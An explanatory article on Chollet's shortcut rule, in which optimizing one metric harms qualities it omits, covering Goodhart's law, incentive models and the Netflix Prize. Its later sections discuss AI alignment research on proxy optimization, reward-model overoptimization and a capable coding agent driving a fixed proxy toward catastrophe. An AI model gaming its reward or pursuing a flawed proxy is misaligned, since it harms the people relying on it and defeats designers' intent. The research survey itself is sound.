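# The Shortcut Rule in Engineering: Meeting One Metric at the Cost of the Goal

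## What the shortcut rule says

According to the shortcut rule, when engineers judge a system by a single number, they will raise that number, but the properties it leaves out will get worse. The name comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Chollet applies the rule mostly to artificial intelligence but presents it as a regular feature of systems design.

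In an ordinary case, an online shop might want software that predicts which product a visitor will buy, so that it can show that product first. The current model is right 90% of the time and answers in 40 milliseconds. A team spends three months comparing candidates on past sales and keeps whichever predicts best. The winner is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of sixty separate models. It is right 93% of the time and takes 900 milliseconds to answer. The page has to load in 200 milliseconds, so the shop cannot use the new model. Nobody made an error, and the new model does predict better, but the team did not compare response times.

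Accuracy is the *metric* here, a number that a fixed procedure produces and that people use to judge success. The *goal* is what the people who chose the metric want from the system, in this case more sales from a page that loads promptly. Response time is an *omitted quality*, a property that belongs to the goal but has no effect on the metric. So are running cost and how easily a different engineer could repair the model next year. A *shortcut* is a way of raising the metric that skips work the goal requires. Adding a sixty-first model to the average is a shortcut because the team avoids the harder job of finding a single fast model that predicts as well. *Optimization pressure* is how hard people or machines push the metric, through search, training, effort or reward. A team that compares three thousand models with a bonus at stake applies much more pressure than one that compares three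 in an afternoon.

### Chollet's wording and its history

The fullest statement of the rule is in the third edition (2025) of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Chollet writes that engineers who concentrate on a single metric improve it "at the expense of everything" it leaves out, though he also assures them that "you will achieve your goal". "Goal" here means the target score, which is narrower than the sense defined above.

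The idea appeared before the name did, in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence and that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper made a milder claim about metrics, that optimizing for one of them "often leads to tradeoffs and shortcuts" in whatever goes unmeasured. It also made an exception for cases where people only want the task done as specified. A task score is then a good measure of success, and the rule doesn't apply because the score omits nothing they want.

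The rule had its name by December 2020. A newsletter item, Dynamically Typed's *Abstraction and Reasoning at NeurIPS 2020*, recorded it from Chollet's talk at that machine learning conference as "you get what you optimize for — at the detriment of everything else". Palermo (2021), reviewing the same talk, described two shortcuts Chollet had in mind. Engineers can build human knowledge of the task into the program, or they can train it on enormous amounts of experience. Both raise the score without making the system any better at learning something new. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python, Second Edition*, which Manning published in October 2021, later used the rule in the heading of a section on setting the right objective.

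The rule's wording became stronger over time, from "often" in 2019 to "will" and "everything" by the third edition. The book supports the stronger version with examples (the Netflix Prize, contests on the Kaggle website, computer chess), not systematic data.

Chollet gives a reason for the shortcut rule, at least in AI. Once researchers fix a task, they can specify what to do as precisely as they like, by writing rules or supplying data. A program that handles only that task is always easier to find than one with general intelligence, so researchers will find the narrow program first, "100% of the time" in Chollet's estimate. The argument applies to other engineering with little change. Many designs reach the same score, and the team builds the one that takes the least effort. This explains reasonably well why teams skip unscored work, but it does not show that unscored qualities decline.

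### Three claims in one sentence

Chollet's sentence packs together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- the metric improves;
- the omitted qualities suffer;
- the focus on the metric is what makes them suffer.

The improvement is usually easy to check, since somebody is already computing the number. But "you will achieve your goal" is too confident, because many teams aim for a number and don't reach it.

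Harm to qualities the metric leaves out is harder to establish, because the project was not measuring them. Often nobody recorded them beforehand either, so the only evidence is an engineer's recollection that the old system was simpler.

Showing that the metric caused the decline is harder still, because it requires some idea of what the same people would have built under a different metric or none. If the shop moved to cheaper servers in the same three months, response time would have risen whatever the team was optimizing. Or the team may have been so short of time that it would have neglected speed whatever the metric. In both cases the metric went up and an omitted quality went down, but the rule would be the wrong explanation.

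### What "at the expense of" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings. An omitted quality might end up worse than before, end up worse than it could have been at the same score, or merely fail to improve while the metric climbs. A result can easily fit one reading but not another, as some invented figures for the shop's model show.

| Response time before | Response time after | Best achievable at 93% accuracy | What happened to speed |
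|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 900 ms | 150 ms | Worse than before, and worse than was possible |
| 40 ms | 900 ms | 900 ms | Worse than before, but unavoidably so at this accuracy |
| 900 ms | 900 ms | 150 ms | Not improved, and worse than was possible |
| 900 ms | 900 ms | 900 ms | Merely not improved |
| 900 ms | 300 ms | 150 ms | Improved, yet still worse than was possible |

"Worse than before" is the natural reading of the words and the easiest to test, if records exist from both dates. To show "worse than was possible," one has to know of a better design that the team passed over. This second reading is also true in nearly every case, since a quality that nobody looked at will rarely reach its best value by chance, so such a finding means little unless the gap is large.

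Much of the criticism of single metrics describes cases where the goal is merely not improved, which hardly counts as harming it. *Machine learning isn't Kaggle competitions* (2014), an engineer's essay, gives the example of a flight search in which airports have inconsistent names, delay records are missing and dates come in odd formats. Cleaning up such data can take 80% of an engineer's time, and training the model, the "fun Kaggle part", comes afterwards. A contestant who starts from a prepared dataset leaves the cleaning undone but does not make the original data any messier.

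Chollet's own examples differ on this point. The complaint about the Netflix Prize is that complexity and computing needs increased, whereas the complaint about chess is that a champion program taught researchers little about human thought, though it did not make their understanding worse.

The strong, literal form of Chollet's rule is that *everything* outside the metric gets worse. One counterexample is enough to refute that, and counterexamples are ordinary. If the shop's team discovers that one of its data sources is mostly noise and removes it, the model may well become both more accurate and faster. The weak form is that *something important* gets worse. This is much more plausible but hard to refute, because a critic who is free to search afterwards will nearly always find some quality that declined and can then declare it important. A fair test therefore requires naming the important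 qualities in advance.

The version of the shortcut rule worth testing is that some important quality, which people would have named beforehand, ends up worse than it was, or clearly worse than in a known alternative with the same score, because the team was looking only at the metric. The strongest version, that everything gets worse than it was, is surely false as a general law, and the weakest, that something could have been better, has almost no content.

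### Ideas that resemble it

In a pure case of the shortcut rule, the metric itself remains entirely correct. The shop's model is right 93% of the time on both last year's visitors and next month's. The problem is entirely in what accuracy doesn't measure. People often confuse the shortcut rule with several related ideas that concern a different kind of failure.

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies to a *proxy*, a metric that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. For example, hospital managers might treat a short stay as a sign of efficient recovery. If they then reward short stays, doctors may send patients home too early, emergency readmissions rise, and length of stay no longer indicates much about recovery. The shop example is different because accuracy was worth having for its own sake, so no link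 between proxy and goal broke. But if a manager treats accuracy as a proxy for the model's overall quality, the slow ensemble is an example of both Goodhart's law and the shortcut rule, as are many real cases.

*Overfitting to the test set* means scoring better on the particular test examples than on new examples of the same kind, so the number itself is wrong. Suppose a team scores 200 versions of an image classifier on the same 1,000 test images, and every version would get 90% of new images right. The scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, or 92.6%, and the team would report an improvement even though that version is no better than the others.

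*Gaming* a metric means deliberately raising it in ways its designers would reject. For example, a help desk whose bonus depends on how many tickets it closes can split every complaint into two tickets. The shortcut rule also applies to work done in good faith, such as the sixty-model ensemble.

The shortcut rule is most likely to be confused with *shortcut learning*, because of the name. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) but fail under harder test conditions. In a lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola gives the example of a cancer detector that relied on a letter R in the corner of the scan instead of the tissue. The letter probably indicated which hospital the scan came from. Shortcut learning refers to a trained model relying on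 an accidental cue like this, while the shortcut rule refers to engineers skipping work. Chollet uses the same word for both, and warns in *Deep Learning with Python* that models "will take any shortcut available to fit their training data". This is partly justified, because training also optimizes one number, and an algorithm does so far more persistently than a person would. In the cancer example, the omitted quality is reliability on scans from another hospital.

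### Earlier versions

Little of this was new in 2019. Writing on management in 1956, V. F. Ridgway argued that quantitative measures of performance have undesirable consequences for an organization as a whole, and that using several measures or a composite does not cure the problem. One of Ridgway's cases was a public employment agency that judged its staff by the number of interviews they held. The staff held many quick interviews and put little effort into finding people jobs. This is an example of the shortcut rule, though Ridgway did not call it that, because the interview count was accurate but the staff neglected the agency's goal.

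In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same pattern in a paper titled "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications.

In the same year, the economist Charles Goodhart made a different point, about British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity that economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, if a central bank notices that two quantities move together and tries to use one to steer the other, they may stop moving together. Goodhart's claim is about prediction and doesn't refer to neglected qualities.

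The psychologist Donald Campbell described both kinds of damage in 1976. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's example was the school achievement test. When test scores become the aim of teaching, they lose their value as an indicator and the teaching gets worse. Only the harm to teaching corresponds to the shortcut rule.

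Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote this in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

Ridgway, Kerr, Campbell and Strathern were mostly concerned with institutions, where one group sets the target and another has to meet it. Chollet's version doesn't require two groups. He refers to "the incentives you give yourself", and an engineer who works alone, picked the metric and has no reason to cheat on it can still end up with a 900-millisecond model.

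## Formal models of what happens to qualities left out of a metric

When people work to improve a metric, a quality it leaves out may get worse, stay the same or improve. Mathematical models help separate these cases by showing which assumptions lead to harm, but they don't show how often real projects meet those assumptions.

### A budget of ten hours

Suppose a team has ten hours a week to make a model more accurate and keep its code maintainable. The value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour adds more than the ninth. At the start, the team spends three hours on each and wastes four, for a total value of √3 + √3, or about 3.46. Then a manager begins to judge the team on accuracy alone.

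| Hours on accuracy | Hours on maintainability | Idle hours | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The team first spends its idle time on accuracy. Accuracy improves while maintainability stays the same, so total value rises. Once the idle time is gone, the team has to take every further hour for accuracy from maintainability, and total value falls until it is lower than at the start.

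The best possible split is five hours each, worth 4.47, so at seven and three the team is only about 2% short of that. Total value doesn't drop below 3.46 until the team spends less than about six minutes a week on maintainability. In this example, moderate pressure helps a lot, and only extreme pressure leaves the team worse off than it would be without the metric.

The fall in value also depends on diminishing returns. If every hour were worth the same, total value would rise from 6 to 10 and stay there, no matter how little time went to maintainability.

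### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied how strongly an employer should reward the part of a job that is easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills in favor of whatever the tests covered.

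In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost for it. The employer pays a base wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The measurement contains random error, so a higher rate also makes the worker's income riskier, and the employer has to compensate for that. If there are two tasks, the employer can measure only the first, and the worker does some of both, the best rate is

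α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and the denominator equals 1. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are also 1, the best rate is 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks are unrelated, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 1, the full value of the measured work. If they compete for the worker's energy, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If they help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5, it rises to 1.5, because an employer who pays for one task also gets some of the other. A bonus for test scores could therefore harm the teaching of higher-order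 skills if drilling the basics takes time from everything else, or improve it if drilling makes everything else easier to teach.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. Contracts for home remodeling rarely include a reward for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their explanation, the homeowner can observe the completion date but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor finds an hour spent on punctuality as tiring as an hour spent on care, and is content to work up to some number of hours without extra pay. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all of the contractor's attention to punctuality. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the hours and will divide them as the homeowner wants. The fixed wage is better even if the contractor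 doesn't mind risk.

This extreme result depends on strong assumptions, such as a contractor who is perfectly indifferent between careful and fast work. Few contractors are, and one who takes pride in the details would give up only some of them for a bonus. The more robust general lesson is that the reward for a measurable task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure.

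The same paper offers two ways around the problem. One is for workers to own the assets they use. If the omitted quality is the condition of a machine, a worker who owns the machine pays for any damage, so strong rewards for output may be reasonable. The other is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. In the budget example, maintainability would get its own hours, which the people working on accuracy could not take.

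These models all concern a worker whose interests differ from the employer's, so they don't cover Chollet's engineer, who works alone and loses sight of everything but the score.

### Metrics that cover only some attributes

A model without wages or conflicting interests comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world and hands the job of improving it to a "robot", which can be any optimizer. The robot pursues a proxy that includes only some of those attributes. The model has three main assumptions:

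- **Shared resources.** More of any attribute uses up some of a common, limited supply, so lowering one attribute always frees something for the others. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- **What utility depends on.** The person's utility rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but at least one is missing.
- **How far optimization runs.** The robot pushes the proxy all the way toward the highest value that the resources allow.

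If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not yet reached its maximum.

An omitted attribute may reach its minimum without doing much harm, if that minimum is high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that any large enough change to the world be either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, full optimization will end at or below that level if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Without compactness, the guarantee fails, because the robot can maximize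 some incomplete proxies without permanently lowering utility.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the robot optimized revenue and engagement quality, utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell. Optimizing any other pair also ended in a loss. If no attribute can go below zero, the best page scores 5 on each, for a total of 20, while fully optimizing two attributes gives them about 7.07 each and the others zero, for a total of 14.1.

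The result depends on each assumption. If an omitted attribute uses none of the shared supply, the robot gains nothing by lowering it. If the robot must hold all the omitted attributes fixed, every gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility, but it is hard to hold attributes fixed when there are many of them and nobody has written them down. Stopping early also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps increase utility if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. If a person keeps revising the proxy, the robot can take a series of such steps.

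*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical critique of the theorem, shows why the requirement of a low floor matters. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. An optimizer that pursues happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a clear loss for a world that began at 3 and 3, with utility 6, but a small gain for one that began at 2 and 2, with utility 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

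Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy must then make things worse overall. The ten-hour team meets this condition because its starting value was 3.46 and the most it can achieve with no maintenance is 3.16. A team that began with two hours on each task and six idle does not meet it. That team starts at 2.83, so it ends better off overall even though its maintainability falls to zero.

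Neth's two measures of loss also match two of the readings of "at the expense of". "Ideal proxy loss" compares the outcome with the best possible outcome, and "actual proxy loss" compares it with the starting point. For the original team, the ideal loss is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 and the actual loss is 3.46 − 3.16 = 0.30, so most of the ideal loss is improvement the team missed.

A metric that includes every attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies of this kind. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both still reach their maximum where satisfaction is sacrificed completely. The theorem proves only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to choose one. The budget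 example suggests that moderate weighting errors can still leave an improvement. If the manager gives accuracy three times its proper weight, the team spends nine hours on accuracy and one on the other quality, for a value of 4.00. The value falls back to its starting level of 3.46 only when accuracy gets about ten times its proper weight.

### Picking a winner from many candidates

Engineers often raise a metric by building many versions of a system and keeping the one with the best score, without shifting effort from one quality to another. This doesn't make any version worse, but the one they keep can still be poor in other respects.

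Suppose the metric and an omitted quality follow a joint normal distribution across the candidates. The best metric score among 100 candidates is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that candidate changes the omitted quality by an expected 2.5 standard deviations times its correlation with the metric.

| Correlation with the metric | Expected omitted quality of the winner, compared with the average candidate |
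|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.75 standard deviations better |
| 0 | No change |
| −0.3 | 0.75 standard deviations worse |

These are averages, and individual results vary widely. Even with a correlation of +0.3, the winner is below average on the omitted quality about 22% of the time. Searching more candidates has a limited effect. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected best score from 2.5 to about 3.9 standard deviations, so with a correlation of −0.3, the expected loss grows from 0.75 to about 1.2.

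The relevant correlation is the one among the available options, which can differ from the correlation in the world at large. If a hundred teams each split ten hours between accuracy and maintainability, the hours spent on the two have a correlation of −1, because every hour spent on one leaves one less for the other. If some teams have five hours and others fifty, the teams with more time will tend to do more of both, so the correlation is likely to be positive. A large open contest might resemble the second case, while its last few finalists, all skilled and short of time, might resemble the first.

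The calculation compares the winner with the average candidate, not with the old system. If every candidate is faster than the old system, even the slowest is an improvement.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy metric can stop tracking the goal under optimization pressure.

The *regressional* case arises because a proxy is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest player is probably good but probably not the best. The gain is smaller than the score implies, and one can allow for that in advance by discounting the score.

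In the *extremal* case, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose each model in the online shop's ensemble adds 15 milliseconds to the response time, and the page allows 200. Up to thirteen models fit within that limit, and in that range more accuracy means more sales. A fourteenth makes the page late, and the relationship breaks down. Studying only small ensembles wouldn't reveal this, because accuracy is an excellent guide to sales in that range.

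In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but a system that selects for length then gets longer answers of the same quality.

*Adversarial.* Somebody with different aims games the proxy, like the help desk that splits each complaint into two tickets.

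The variants often occur together, and some readers doubt that they belong under one name. An online commentary, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one for the shortcut rule, because noise in a score makes people overestimate their progress but isn't in itself a reason to expect that anything got worse. The extremal variant is closest to Chollet's complaint, because a quality that was safe to ignore under light optimization comes to determine whether the system is usable.

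### Errors with heavy tails

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens when extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, where they are very rare. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between M and G. Most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G. They keep only the candidates with the highest M and make the cutoff increasingly strict.

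The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. Under a power law, which roughly describes city sizes, very large values are unusual but far more common than under a bell curve.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the discrepancy | As the cutoff gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, though its correlation with the metric among the top candidates slowly approaches zero |
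| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | The metric becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal |
| Power law with the lighter tail | Power law | The correlation among the top candidates becomes negative |

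El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. The difference depends on how errors in the metric are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, a candidate needs both real merit and some luck to get a very high score, but under a power law one enormous error is enough, so the candidates at the very top are there because of luck.

For discrepancies with heavy tails, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. This minimum is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply when the discrepancies follow a bell curve. In that case, picking the best of a hundred works very well at a correlation of 0.9.

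Even in the strong version, strict selection does no worse on average than choosing a candidate at random, as long as the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is independent of the goal. This is because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing the cutoff as a worse one. Selection can do worse than random only if the largest discrepancies favor bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed discrepancies, and the average value of the goal falls without limit as the cutoff rises.

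They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest metric scored 986 on satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't present this as evidence about real platforms, but it does show that the version with the highest metric can be far from the best for the user even when the metric and satisfaction correlate well overall.

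These results apply to the shortcut rule if the goal is the metric plus an omitted quality, G = M + Q. The discrepancy ξ is then −Q, and a heavy tail means that a few candidates score extremely badly on the omitted quality. But when G and ξ are independent, M and Q must be negatively correlated, so the trade-off is already in the assumptions. If Q were independent of the metric, selecting on the metric would not change Q's average, however heavy its tail. Heavy tails can make an existing trade-off much worse but don't create one. The results therefore depend heavily on G and ξ being independent, an assumption that a later formalization, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops.

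Developers who train language models on human ratings often penalize the model for differing too much, statistically, from the original model. In a 2024 paper that Cross and colleagues cite, Kwa and colleagues found that this penalty does not solve the problem when errors in the reward have heavy tails.

### How far it is safe to push

In many of these models, moderate pressure helps but extreme pressure hurts. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI can't rely on stopping at the turning point, because nobody can locate it in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what the system does. They conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

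Their argument is most convincing for goals that nobody can measure, such as acting as people would really want, and much weaker in ordinary engineering. The online shop can find the turning point by timing the page, without a theory of its metric. Neth considers stopping as soon as things get worse a plausible strategy, but points out that the damage may be delayed or have an unrelated cause. Both difficulties apply to maintainability, since messy code often raises costs only a year later, and in somebody else's budget.

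Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy for the designer's preferences about outcomes. An agent that knows nothing does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over, but one that skillfully pursues an arbitrary objective can do far more. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, which is dangerous because it is competent. If it acted at random, it would hardly get a single change accepted. Under their conditions, a designer could avoid catastrophe at full capability only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about the true preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe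 and also produces something valuable.

Cross and colleagues illustrate how a small error in a proxy can lead an optimizer to a bad outcome. A railway junction has two switches and therefore four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A proxy values the other three settings correctly but mistakenly gives the crash the highest value, so a perfect optimizer will choose the crash every time. They recommend looking at designs that optimize less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options. If one option in 1,000 has a falsely perfect score, a maximizer always picks it, while a random choice from the top 100 picks it one time in a hundred. However, the quantilizer also usually misses the best option.

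### When the rule follows and when it fails

The first five conditions below are enough for an omitted quality to get worse. The sixth determines whether the project as a whole is worse off.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Work on the metric uses time, money or computing power that the quality needs | The quality stays put, or improves if the same work serves both |
| The team has no slack left | The metric improves at no cost to the quality |
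| The quality is above its floor | It has nowhere to fall |
| The pressure continues after the slack is gone | The quality stays near its starting level |
| Nobody protects the quality with a required minimum, separate staff, ownership or a revised metric | The team has to raise the metric in some other way, or stop |
| The quality matters enough that no gain in the metric can make up for losing it | The quality gets worse, but the project still improves |

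When engineers choose among finished candidates, one condition replaces the first two: the metric and the quality must be negatively correlated among those candidates. The chosen candidate is then likely to be worse than the average candidate on that quality. It will not be worse than the old system, however, if the candidates as a group were already much better than that system.

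## Two case histories: the Netflix Prize and computer chess

Chollet's main examples of the shortcut rule are the Netflix Prize and computer chess. The Netflix records support part of his account. Whether the shortcut in chess sacrificed the goal depends on whose goal one means.

### The contest

In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-mail rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix used predicted ratings to choose which films to recommend. (Chollet's textbook dates the challenge to 2009, the year it ended.)

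Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings, each from one to five whole stars, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) points out that almost 99% of the possible pairs of customer and film still had no rating. Contestants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix withheld. Netflix reported their scores on half of these, the quiz set, on a public leaderboard. Scores on the other half, the test set, stayed secret and decided the prize, so a team could not win by overfitting to the leaderboard.

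The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Film | Predicted | Actual | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squared errors average 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is about 0.91 stars. Because of the squaring, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones with the same total. If the same two stars of error were spread evenly over the three films, the RMSE would be 0.67.

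Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so a winning entry had to reach 0.8572, less than a tenth of a star lower.

Under the official rules, which Netflix (2006) published at the start, the judges only had to check that a team's code and description could have produced its predictions. Nobody tested qualities the metric omitted, such as how long the program took to run, how much memory it used or whether it could handle new ratings. Netflix reserved the right to assess entries in other ways but promised that this would not affect who won. The rules protected one quality besides accuracy by requiring winners to describe their method well enough for another practitioner to reproduce the results.

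### From two models to hundreds

In 2007 a team called BellKor won the first of the contest's annual $50,000 progress prizes. Its entry blended 107 sets of predictions. The team reported working more than 2,000 hours on it, according to *Big & Personal* (2013) by Xavier Amatriain of Netflix.

Netflix's engineers received the source code and picked the two best models. One used matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers learned from the ratings, and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together. Each beat Cinematch easily, and a weighted average of the two did better than either.

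| System | RMSE | Share of the final improvement over Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | None |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | 55% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.8914 | 63% |
| The two models blended | 0.88 | 74% |
| BellKor's 107 results (2007) | 0.8712 | 84% |
| Winning entry (2009) | 0.8554 | 100% |

These are quiz scores, which differ slightly from the test scores that decided the prize. Amatriain doesn't specify the set for the two models and their blend, but Feuerverger and colleagues list 0.8914 as a quiz score. Comparing the blend with the test scores instead (0.9525 for Cinematch and 0.8567 for the winner) gives a share of 76%. About three quarters is a fair estimate, though the true share could be anywhere from 69% to 80% if the 0.88 is rounded.

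The last quarter of the required improvement took hundreds of models and nearly two more years, during which rival teams merged to combine their predictions. One contestant recounts in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Engineering & Science, 2010) working alone and unemployed for most of a year and ending up on a team with members from eleven countries.

A simple calculation shows why teams kept adding models and why each one helped less. Suppose n models all have the same RMSE, s, their errors average zero, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their predictions then has an RMSE of

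s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each model's error, s, is 0.895 and the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is 0.93, two models together have an error of 0.879, close to what Netflix found for its pair. Ten have an error of 0.866 and a hundred 0.863. The second model lowers the error by 0.016, while models 11 to 100 together lower it by 0.003. The real teams also improved their individual models and looked for ones that made different mistakes, so they reduced the error further. But if every model takes about the same amount of computation to run, a hundred take fifty times as much as two.

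By the end, teams were competing over tiny differences in the metric. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merged team, submitted the winning entry on July 26, 2009. Twenty minutes later, a rival group called The Ensemble submitted one that scored 0.856714 on the test set, against the winner's 0.856704. Under the rules, only four decimal places counted, so the teams tied and the earlier entry won.

Some of the differences between the teams' scores may have been noise. People don't always give the same film the same rating twice, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and Amatriain writes that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold. In an experiment reported in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), the same people rated the same items five times, and one of three recommender systems could come out either best or worst depending on the round. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*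 (2017) estimates that if Cinematch was already close to the best possible system, there was up to a 30% chance that the wrong winner was chosen.

That is hard to accept for the contest as a whole. If people change their ratings independently of one another, most of the changes cancel out over 1.4 million test ratings, so a system's score moves by less than 0.001. The winner beat Cinematch by nearly a hundred times that amount, but its lead over The Ensemble, 0.00001, was far too small to be meaningful.

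### What Netflix used

Netflix used two algorithms from the contest but declined the final ensemble that won the $1 million prize, after testing some of the ensemble's new methods. The two it used were the matrix factorization and Boltzmann models of 2007, and Amatriain wrote in 2013 that they were still part of the recommendation engine. The popular version of the story, in which Netflix paid $1 million for an algorithm and never used it, omits these earlier models. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million Challenge* has the best-known headline, which is accurate about the winning entry, and the article quotes Netflix's statement that it had put the two earlier algorithms into production.

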